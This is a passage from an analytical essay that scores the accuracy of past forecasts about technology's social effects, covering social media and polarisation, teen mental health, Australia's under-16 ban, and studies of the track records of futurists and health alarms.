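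Cass Sunstein's forecast that people would sort themselves into like-minded groups was wrong for most readers of the early web, but it fits Facebook better. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook, examined what American users saw around the 2020 election and found the audience for political news far more divided than earlier studies of web browsing had found.

The same project tested whether changing what people saw would change their opinions. The researchers randomly assigned tens of thousands of consenting users to different versions of the platforms.

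| What the researchers changed | For how long | What else changed | Hostility to the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, in place of the algorithm's ranking | Three months | Less time on the platform, and more posts from untrustworthy sources | No detectable change |
| No reshared posts on Facebook | Three months | Less political news seen, and less knowledge of the news | No detectable change |
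| About a third fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | Three months | Less uncivil language seen | No detectable change |
| Account deactivated | Six weeks, against one for the comparison group | Less political activity, mostly online | No detectable change |

These results count against the idea that a different feed would quickly calm American politics. They don't show that social media played no part in making it hostile, because most participants had already used the platforms for years when the experiments began. The experiments also didn't change how participants' friends, politicians and newspapers behaved, so the researchers could not measure the effect of changing a whole country's feeds. And they took place in the weeks before a presidential election, when few people change their minds.

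Around the election, Meta made emergency changes to its algorithm to reduce untrustworthy news. Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 letter to *Science* that the ordinary feed in the experiment therefore contained less of this news than usual, which would hide some of the harm the feed normally did. The project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, thought the research was sound but called it "independence by permission" because Meta controlled the data.

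Two other experiments did find effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly chose some of 2,844 Facebook users to give up the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left ended up less polarised in their views but less informed about the news. In a 2024 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale among those who saw fewer such posts, and cooled by about as much among those who saw more. Political feeds can affect hostility, but the measured effects are small and depend on what the researchers change.

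### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Surveys of teenagers show a similar rise. Researchers agree about the timing, but not about how much of the rise social media caused.

In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, made the best-known case that the effect is small. They analyzed surveys of 355,358 American and British adolescents in thousands of ways, because small choices about which questions to include can change the result. Technology use was associated with lower well-being but explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being between adolescents. Scientific American, quoted in Future, said that eating potatoes had nearly the same association.

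The comparison with potatoes is misleading because a factor can explain very little of the variation between people and still harm many of them. Suppose half of a large group of students use a platform, and 27% of the users are depressed, compared with 25% of the others. Platform use would explain only about 0.05% of the variation in depression, an eighth of Orben and Przybylski's upper limit. If it caused the difference, it would still add 20,000 cases for every million users.

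Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge replied that Orben and Przybylski had combined data that should be kept separate, such as boys with girls and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation with poor mental health at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain 2% to 4% of the variation. That is several times larger than Orben and Przybylski's estimate, but it does not show whether social media use causes poor mental health, since unhappy girls may spend more time online.

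Studies that follow the same children help a little with that problem. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) reports on yearly surveys of 1,195 Melbourne students. Those who used social media for more than two hours a day were 6.3 percentage points more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than an hour. The gap was largest for girls aged 12 and 13, at 10.8 points, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 18.9. In 2022, Orben and colleagues found something similar in British data, where heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. Both studies could adjust only for measured differences between children.

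Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which created a natural experiment. Braghieri and colleagues matched the dates for 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national student health survey, and compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. They calculated that this was equivalent to a two-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%.

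The harm seems to have come from students comparing themselves with others. It was greater for those who lived off campus, were poorer or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and students at colleges with Facebook came to believe that their classmates drank more. Under assumptions that Braghieri and colleagues call relatively strong, Facebook accounted for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. But their data don't cover younger teenagers, and they concern Facebook as it was from 2004 to 2006, when few people could use it on a phone.

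Deactivation experiments give effects of similar size. People who left Facebook for four weeks in 2018 reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reported that deactivating accounts before the 2020 election improved users' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Women under 25 accounted for the Instagram gain, which fits Haidt's emphasis on girls, but people over 35 accounted for the Facebook gain. Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The participants also knew they had given up their accounts, so some may have reported the improvement they expected.

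In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist sceptical of Haidt, pooled 27 experiments on social media and mental health and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his research partner Zach Rausch replied that many of the experiments lasted a week or less, when people may feel worse because they miss the platform, and that longer ones mostly found a benefit from cutting back.

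Haidt's most important reply is that experiments on individuals miss the main harm. A girl who quits Instagram alone loses touch with friends who are still on it, but if they all quit, they might start meeting again. Braghieri and colleagues make a similar argument for their own design, because Facebook reached whole campuses at once. But their estimate for a whole campus is about the same size as the estimate for individual adults in 2018. If the group effect were the main one, the campus estimate should probably have been much larger, unless the group effect depends on smartphones or on being younger than 18.

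Critics of Haidt also dispute the international evidence. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski compared Facebook's spread in 72 countries between 2008 and 2019 with surveys of nearly a million people, and found no sign that well-being fell as Facebook spread. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature*, wrote that the science did not support its claim of an epidemic caused by technology. Haidt answers that nobody has offered another explanation for the simultaneous decline in teenagers' mental health in several English-speaking countries. That is a fair challenge, but the lack of a rival explanation is weak evidence for his own when the trends elsewhere vary so much.

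There is less direct evidence on Turkle's claim. People who left Facebook in 2018 spent more time with family and friends, which supports it, but they also watched more television alone.

### Australia's ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Social Media Today reports that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first three months.

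Most children stayed on the platforms after the ban began. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the online safety regulator's first evaluation of the ban, compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave just before it began and three months later.

| | Before the ban | March to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
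| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought that most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The regulator concluded that it was too early to judge the policy, and a simple calculation supports that conclusion. Even if every child who gave up an account gained as much as Braghieri's students lost, average well-being would rise by only 0.103 × 0.085, or about 0.009 standard deviations, which is too little for a survey of 803 children to detect.

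*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 people and compared adolescents just below the age limit with those just above it. After three months, more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, but the test at the age limit itself showed no clear difference. The sample was only large enough to detect a very large effect, such as a cut in daily use from 90% to 45%, so the study could easily have missed a modest one.

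Later evidence on the ban is no more encouraging. In July 2026, 105 of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 said they had kept or created an account since the ban began, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the regulator is investigating five platforms and that the government plans to double the maximum fine. So far the ban has mainly been a test of whether platforms would check ages, and it provides little evidence on whether social media harms teenagers.

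### The American verdicts

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and it awarded $6 million in damages. A campaigner linked the decision to a verdict in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies were appealing by mid-July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

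The verdict supports the critics' claim that the design of the platforms could injure a particular user, which jurors accepted after hearing evidence from both sides. It does not show how common such injuries are, because a civil jury decides only whether a product was a substantial factor in one person's harm. Its finding could be right even if the platforms did not harm most teenagers.

### Orben's cycle of panics

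Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, tried to explain why these arguments keep returning. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of American children, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and compared them to alcoholics. Few parents today would mind if their children listened to more radio drama.

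Orben describes a cycle of four stages. People start to worry about a new technology that takes up children's time. Politicians gain by sharing the worry, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start again by asking whether the new medium harms children, and only later ask which children, what content and how much. Before they finish, another technology arrives and people start to worry about that instead.

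In Orben's account, a panic about a new technology ends when people lose interest, whether or not anyone has found out if the fear was justified. Her account therefore doesn't support the conclusion that critics of social media are wrong because critics of radio were. Earlier fears about television and children ended in much the same way, and some of the claims about aggression may well have been right. Orben thinks that harmful technologies will come sooner or later and that researchers need to spot them quickly.

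If people worry about every medium that children take up, as Orben argues, then the worry of many parents and politicians about social media is weak evidence that it does harm. A critic needs evidence that would look different if the medium were harmless, such as the results from the colleges. Haidt's opponents could call it a retreat that he narrowed his claim to girls and social media, but Orben says researchers should take this step first and usually reach it late.

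She also argues that governments can't wait for the evidence to be complete, because by then a technology is too well established to change easily. She suggests acting early, monitoring the results and correcting the policy. Australia's ban, with its two years of repeated surveys, largely follows this approach, although it came long after teenagers had become regular users of the platforms.

### The provisional score

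| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enthusiasts** | | | |
| Shirky: groups form and act without organisations | Right | Right | About right |
| Ghonim and others: social media brings down dictators and leads to democracy | Right for some dictators, mostly wrong for democracy | Wrong so far | Far too high |
| **Critics** | | | |
| Morozov: authoritarian governments use the internet to keep control | Right | Right | About right, though he expected too little of online protest |
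| Turkle: constant connection replaces company | Partly right | No date | Open |
| Haidt: social media is a main cause of the rise in teenage mental illness | Probably right that it harms some, especially younger girls | Fits the United States better than the world | Probably too high |
| Haidt: four reforms improve mental health within two years | Open | Open | Open |

Several findings could change the marks for Haidt. The regulator will survey Australian children again in late 2026 and late 2027, and Bilston, Brown and colleagues plan four rounds of their own (*Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, 2026). If platforms start checking ages properly and use among under-16s falls by half or more, the critics should expect well-being to improve in that group but not among slightly older children. If that doesn't happen, Haidt's claim about scale will be very hard to defend. If use doesn't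 fall, neither an improvement nor the lack of one would be strong evidence.

Trials that assign whole schools or year groups to give up social media together would test Haidt's argument about groups directly. A benefit several times larger than the 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations found for individuals would support his argument, and one of about the same size would suggest that social media explains only a modest part of the rise in teenage depression. For politics, researchers still need to compare whole regions with and without a platform, or with different feeds, over several years. They can't easily run that experiment, so the comparison will probably depend on a government blocking a platform in some places and not others.

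## What studies of whole sets of forecasts and warnings found

The records of famous forecasters such as Stoll, Postman and Keynes can't show how well people usually forecast, so a few researchers have chosen a set of forecasts or warnings and then judged every one they could. In the larger studies, between a third and a half of forecasts came true, and in a study of health alarms a little over half were valid.

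### Devices and effects

Wise found that Americans between 1890 and 1940 forecast the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. The difference was statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance, but his abstract gives no figure for its size.

O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, an extract from a textbook, reports that Wise sorted the forecasts into 18 fields. The hit rate ranged from 18% for housing (22 forecasts) to 78% for new materials (18 forecasts), with a median of 45%. The middle half of the fields fell between 38% and 51%. If the other fields also had about 20 forecasts each, luck alone would have produced roughly that spread, even if all fields were equally easy to forecast. But the gap between housing and new materials is probably too large for luck to explain. One possible reason is that a chemist can make a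 new material in a laboratory, while builders, buyers and lenders all have to accept a new kind of house.

Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject made no difference. The main weakness of his study is that he could score only forecasts clear enough to judge. Forecasts of effects are often vaguer than forecasts of devices, so he may have had to leave out more of them.

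In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected predictions by experts and others about how the telephone would affect people's lives, and asked which methods of forecasting had worked. He thought the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and the market together. In 1878, for example, Alexander Graham Bell told investors that wires would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office, and that other wires would link cities. However, Bell and the managers who followed him were also building the network, so their forecasts came true partly because they carried out their plans.

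Forecasts of the telephone's social effects are hard to score even with hindsight. Pool argued that the telephone helped firms crowd into skyscrapers, because messengers no longer had to carry every note between floors, but that it also helped people and businesses move to the suburbs. Forecasters who predicted either denser or more spread-out cities could therefore claim to be right. The assessment may also change over time. According to a post on ibiblio, an online public library, the telephone is changing again with the arrival of mobile phones.

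*Futurism's Track Record*, an online post based on wide reading about past predictions, reaches a view similar to Wise's. It describes futurists as fairly good at judging which technologies were feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. The post presents these as impressions, so it adds little to Wise's evidence.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

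In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright's eight experts rated these forecasts on a scale that included "Not Yet" and "Oops". *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) counts about 45% of them as accurate. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defence.

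Accuracy differed widely between fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, while no other field did better than about 50%. He thought this was because the trends in computing were already visible in 1967. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data.

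Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that for each innovation, one could find a responsible person who would argue that it had a "great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. They may have meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, or that each of those 90 to 95 had a good chance of arriving, perhaps as low as 65%.

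Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which covers chances from about 17% to 83%. If the items on the main list were more likely than that, each had a chance above 83%, and at least 83 of the 100 should have arrived. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but a list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything other than a prediction.

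The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, was surprised by the low score and marked the same list himself. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000, about four points more than Albright had found, and that another 25% were close. The score therefore depended more on whether near misses counted as hits than on which of the two men did the marking.

The main weakness of Albright's study is that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so we can't tell how many of the hits were obvious at the time. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, were also too vague for the judges to agree on. The list consists almost entirely of devices, so it provides little evidence about how well Kahn and Wiener foresaw the effects of technology.

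### Forecasts that came true on the wrong date

Muehlhauser also commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Researchers at a consultancy extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports, mostly by governments and international bodies, that looked at least ten years ahead. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy and natural resources as well as technology. The researchers could establish what happened for 435 of them.

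A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Of the 32 from Kahn and Wiener's book, 12 did. The researchers then dropped 12 forecasts whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years. Of the remaining 423, 236 (56%) came true at some point, so 84 forecasts named an event that did happen but missed its date by more than the rule allowed.

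Mullins concluded that forecasters were as likely to be too late as too early, but that applies only to events that had happened by the time of the study. The events in the other 187 forecasts had not happened, and any that happen later will have been forecast too early. Forecasts were therefore probably too early more often than too late.

Mullins also estimated what guessing would have scored, which few such studies do. Someone who picked dates at random would have been right 21% of the time, so the formula for skill gives

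S = (0.36 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.19

This uses the 36% success rate among the 423 forecasts. Muehlhauser does not find this estimate of chance convincing. Anyone who wanted to know the world's population in 2000 would have extended the existing trend rather than picked a number or a date at random, and forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time in this study.

Forecasts from panels of experts did worst among the methods with a large sample, at 16%. This is weak support for Wise's doubts about expertise, because nearly all of the panel forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and its questions may have been harder. The report also included some strange forecasts, such as that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the American army had used the bazooka since 1942.

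### Are futurists any good?

Karnofsky chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein to see how well people forecast when they think seriously about the future but are not famous for being right. He considered only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Arb Research judged that Asimov and Clarke each got about half or slightly less of these right, and Heinlein about 35%.

Karnofsky concluded that the record looked "fine", meaning that the three were not oracles but did better than blind guessing. Asimov impressed him most, because his correct predictions were often detailed and not obvious. He thought much less of Heinlein, some of whose correct predictions were very safe, such as that nobody would travel through time. Heinlein also contradicted himself, predicting in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it.

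The judges rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something "prescient" that no trend pointed to. This is a sensible approach when there is no known rate at which predictions would come true by chance, but the judges knew which ones had come true. People rarely call a failed prediction prescient, so the judges may have given the highest ratings too readily to the successful ones. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for "fine" and that the verdict is a judgement call.

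Luu reached the opposite conclusion. Every futurist he took from Wikipedia's list had a poor record. He could give an accuracy percentage to only three of the eight: Michio Kaku (3%), Kurzweil (7%) and Patrick Dixon (10%). The others had made too few predictions, or had made them too vaguely or too far ahead. Luu wrote that Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop.

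The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The futurists on Luu's list became known for bold predictions, usually by applying one big idea to every subject, while the novelists made their predictions in passing. Luu also scored more strictly than Arb, but that alone would not explain the whole difference, since Asimov still gets 35% on the harshest count. The rest of the disagreement is about how accurate a forecast has to be. Being right a third of the time on hard questions 30 years ahead may be impressive, but it is a poor basis for a plan that fails if the prediction is wrong.

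Luu also thought that the accurate forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, knew their subject deeply and learned from their earlier mistakes. This seems to contradict Wise, who found that expertise in the subject made no difference. Wise's evidence is better on this point, because Luu picked the accurate forecasters from memory, knowing that they had been right. But Luu may mean something narrower than expertise, since the forecasters he cites worked inside companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and saw information that other engineers did not.

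Another of his accurate forecasters, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100% with conservative predictions, mostly bets against other people's bad ones. So a perfect record can come from choosing easy questions as well as from unusual foresight.

The same person can score very differently in another set of predictions. The psychologist Stuart Vyse (1997) compared predictions by experts, including Asimov, with predictions by psychics. Asimov got none right. The experts averaged 7.3 predictions each, and someone who is right 44% of the time would get seven in a row wrong less than once in fifty attempts. So either these predictions were harder than those Arb found, or Vyse marked more strictly.

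Unlike most of the other studies, Vyse's has a comparison group, the psychics. The experts were right 16% of the time and the psychics 6%, a difference that could have been luck. When Vyse included partly correct predictions, the rates were 35% and 14%, a difference unlikely to be luck. But the psychics made nearly twice as many predictions each, and theirs may have been wilder, so their scores are not a good measure of how an ordinary guesser would have done.

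The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right, including those about motorways and guerrilla warfare. This high score needs scrutiny because "at least partly" is a generous standard and Wells was already famous for his foresight when the scorer chose him.

### What a hit rate of 40% is worth

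| Scorer | Forecasts | Judges | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Wise | Under half; 45% in the median field |
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 | Eight experts | About 45% |
| Hines | The same 100 | Hines | 49%, or 74% with near misses |
| Mullins | 435 long-range forecasts from official and other reports | A team of researchers | 35% on time; 56% at any date |
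| Arb | Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Staff and contractors | About 35% to 50% |
| Luu | Three futurists | Luu | 3% to 10% |
| Vyse | A group of experts | Vyse | 16%, or 35% with partial hits |

A forecaster who is wrong more often than right would do better to toss a coin only if each question had two equally likely answers. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) describes an essay in which Pool explained why. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A good analyst will forecast the third, but will also say that this forecast is probably wrong, since the chance of one of the others is 0.6. On questions like these, the best possible hit rate is 40%.

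Old forecasts rarely come with such a list, and hardly any forecasters said how confident they were. Muehlhauser looked for studies of long-range forecasts that avoided these problems and found none. He adds that few forecasters had much reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their answers. These studies therefore show that people who called such forecasts "very likely" were overconfident, but they can't show how skilled the forecasters were.

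### True and false health alarms

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did for warnings roughly what Wise did for predictions. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a collection of public controversies over technology. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, Mazur planned to judge such cases again using two or more decades of further evidence. He used 31 health alarms from 1948 to 1971, about subjects such as fluoridated water, DDT, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. This sample is especially useful because Lawless chose the cases long before anyone could know how many alarms would hold up.

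Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) valid, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. With so few cases, chance could easily have shifted that percentage, and a plausible range is about 40% to 75%.

He then looked for early signs that separated true alarms from false ones. Alarms that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were less likely to be true if they appeared when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference, and warnings hyped by journalists or campaigners were as likely to be valid as those treated routinely.

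These signs can mislead, as they did with the pesticide DDT. Rachel Carson raised the alarm in *Silent Spring* (1962). She had some scientific training but was writing as a journalist and citizen, and her book came out soon after two other scares, a false one over weedkiller on cranberries and a true one over the drug thalidomide. Both signs suggested a false alarm, but she was right that DDT harmed wildlife.

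Mazur tested the signs on the same 31 cases in which he found them, so some may be patterns that would not appear in a new set. The finding about scientists is also somewhat circular, because later scientists decided which warnings were valid and may have been more inclined to accept those that began with research like their own. Even so, this sign is useful because a reader can check it as soon as a warning appears.

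### Why four false alarms in 88 does not mean that 95% of warnings are true

The European Environment Agency's finding that only four of 88 supposed false alarms were clearly false comes from Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people in industry, universities and campaign groups. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They compared each case with reviews by international and national scientific bodies, and accepted four:

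- the American government's decision in 1971 to have farmers plant more maize, in case a crop disease returned
- its attempt in 1976 to vaccinate everyone against a swine flu that never spread
- its 1977 requirement for warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener
- its reluctance to allow producers to kill germs in food with radiation

Only the last two of these concern a technology that people feared.

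The other 84 warnings, or 95%, were not necessarily true, because the study defined a false alarm narrowly. Regulators had to have acted on the warning, and there had to be at least "high confidence", meaning 67% to 95%, in the evidence that the harm was not real. The claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella caused autism therefore did not count as a false alarm. Large studies found no link, but health agencies had gone on recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classed the case as an "unregulated alarm".

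| Hansen and Tickner's category | Share of the 88 | Was the warning true? |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | About a third | Yes |
| "The jury is still out" | About a third | Unknown |
| No regulation, a risk defined too narrowly, or a remedy with risks of its own | Most of the rest | Mixed |
| False alarm | Four cases | No |

The undecided third matters most. Hansen and Tickner included the warning that mobile phones cause brain cancer in this group, because few studies had followed people for more than ten years. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, so at least one of the undecided warnings now looks false. The evidence for others may have grown stronger. A definition that demands strong evidence of safety will leave many cases undecided, because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner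 wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

The 95% figure depends heavily on the rule for counting a warning as true. If the rule were reversed, so that a warning counted as true only when there was strong evidence of harm, about a third of the same 88 would clearly pass.

Mazur's figure of 58% is a better guide to how often warnings are true, because he started with warnings of all kinds, while Hansen and Tickner started with warnings that somebody had already called false. His book was one of their main sources. If all 13 of his false alarms were among their 88, they declined to accept at least nine of them as false. This does not necessarily mean they disagreed with him about the science, since some of those alarms may never have led to regulation.

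Hansen and Tickner also concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings. Their evidence can't support this, because the agency deliberately chose cases in which warnings had been neglected. For its first volume it had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones, but that may only mean that few companies had kept a list. The study does show that lists of supposed false alarms are unreliable. Some writers had dismissed acid rain as a scare, for example, although American government scientists found that it had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. A list used to show that critics are usually wrong probably includes a good number of true warnings.

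All the warnings in Mazur's study, and most of those in Hansen and Tickner's, were about health or the environment, where doctors and biologists can often measure the harm. Warnings about work, family life or politics are harder to test, and Wise found that people forecast devices better than their effects. The share of these warnings that proved true may well be lower than 58%, but none of the studies scored them separately.

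## Direction, timing and scale compared, and why forecasts missed

The table below combines the marks that critics and enthusiasts received for each technology. The direction column counts their claims that were right, partly right and wrong. A claim was partly right if it held for only some people or if only part of it was right. The table leaves out dismissers, the American commission of 1966 (which forecast neither great harm nor great good), and forecasts that are still open or too vague to mark.

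| Technology | Side | Direction: right / partly / wrong | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machines | Critics | 1 / 0 / 3 | Mostly too early | Too low for the trades, far too high for the country |
| | Enthusiasts | 3 / 0 / 1 | Too early on pay | About right for trade, far too low for harm |
| Machines and jobs, from 1930 | Critics | 1 / 0 / 2 | Wrong where dated | Far too high where it can be scored |
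| | Enthusiasts | 2 / 0 / 0 | Right on income, wrong on hours | Right on income, too high on leisure |
| Electricity | Critics | 2 / 0 / 0 | Right | Far too high for shocks, unknown for utilities |
| | Enthusiasts | 3 / 1 / 0 | Roughly right for factories, wrong on hours | Right for factories, too high elsewhere |
| Television | Critics | 1 / 2 / 2 | No dates | Too high where it can be scored |
| | Enthusiasts | 0 / 1 / 1 | Later than hoped | Too high |
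| Early internet | Critics | 1 / 3 / 0 | No dates | About right for surveillance, too high for isolation |
| | Enthusiasts | 3 / 0 / 2 | Right on use and cost, otherwise early or wrong | Right on use and cost, far too high on power |
| Social media (provisional) | Critics | 1 / 2 / 0 | Right on governments, otherwise mixed | About right on governments, probably too high on teenagers |
| | Enthusiasts | 1 / 1 / 0 | Right on organising, wrong so far on democracy | About right on organising, far too high on democracy |
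| **All** | **Critics** | **7 / 7 / 7** | | |
| | **Enthusiasts** | **12 / 3 / 4** | | |

Forecasters on both sides who gave dates set them too early more often than too late. Critics usually overstated the scale of the harm, except when they spoke for a single trade. Enthusiasts forecast well how many people would use a machine and what it would cost, but they overestimated how much it would increase leisure, advance democracy or spread power. This fits Wise's finding that people forecast devices better than effects.

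### How much of the direction score is luck

From television onwards, ten of the critics' 12 claims about direction in the table were at least partly right (83%), compared with six of the enthusiasts' nine (67%). This is weak support for the critics' reputation for having seen the right dangers in recent technologies, because seven of the ten were only partly right. That rating was easy to get, since television and the internet affected so many people in so many ways that some were bound to be worse off.

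Of the 21 claims from television onwards, nine (43%) had mixed outcomes. Someone who knew nothing about these technologies and always forecast harm would be at least partly right about all nine. If the other outcomes were equally likely to be good or bad, they would also be right about half of those, for a total of 71%. The critics' hit rate of 83% therefore gives them only about 0.4 on the chance-corrected score S, where 0 is no better than guessing. With one hit fewer, they would have scored about 0.1.

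Giving half a mark for a partly right claim is fairer. Random guessing would then score 50% on average, however common mixed outcomes are, as long as good and bad outcomes are equally likely.

| Half marks for partly right | Critics | S | Enthusiasts | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 10.5 of 21 (50%) | 0 | 13.5 of 19 (71%) | 0.42 |
| From television onwards | 6.5 of 12 (54%) | 0.08 | 5 of 9 (56%) | 0.11 |
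| All technologies, without claims that continued a trend | 9.5 of 20 (48%) | −0.05 | 9.5 of 15 (63%) | 0.27 |

On this count the critics' advantage disappears, and across all the technologies the enthusiasts did better. But some of the enthusiasts' claims were easy to get right. Keynes and Steinmetz forecast that working hours would fall when they were already falling, Keynes that incomes would keep growing, and Cairncross that communication would keep getting cheaper. Without those four claims and Rifkin's that fewer people would make goods, the enthusiasts' score drops to 0.27. Someone guessing would do that well on 15 claims more than one time in ten. The forecasters are also famous, so neither score measures how well ordinary critics or enthusiasts did.

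A correct forecast is less likely to be luck if it is specific. Someone guessing would be right a quarter as often if they had to pick the main losers from four plausible groups as well as forecast harm. Agre's detailed forecast about surveillance therefore deserves more credit than a warning that computers would be bad for society, though both score the same for direction.

### Why effects came late

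People usually take up a new technology along an S-shaped curve. Most people learn about it from those who already have it, so adoption is slow while there are few users to learn from. It speeds up as users multiply, then slows again when few people are left to convince. The usual formula for the curve is

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where A(t) is the share of people or firms using the technology in year t, K is the share that will eventually use it, m is the year when half of those have it, r sets the speed, and e is about 2.718. Going from 10% to 90% of the final level takes about 4.4/r years.

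Electric motors supplied 25% of the power driving American factory machines in 1909 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling (K) of 100%, has a growth rate (r) of about 0.12 per year and reaches its halfway point in 1918. It predicts 52% for 1919, close to the actual 53%. On this curve, the rise from 10% to 90% took about 37 years. The share of American families with a television rose from about 10% to 90% in roughly 12 years.

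Early figures can lead a forecaster to predict too little or too much. The motors' share was under 1% in 1889 and under 5% in 1899, and a straight line through those points would have given no more than 15% by 1919. Someone who saw the share grow at least fivefold between 1899 and 1909, and expected it to do so again by 1919, would have forecast more than 100%. Dismissers make the first mistake and enthusiasts make the second, though a critic who expects a machine to take everyone's job within ten years also assumes that early growth will continue at the same rate.

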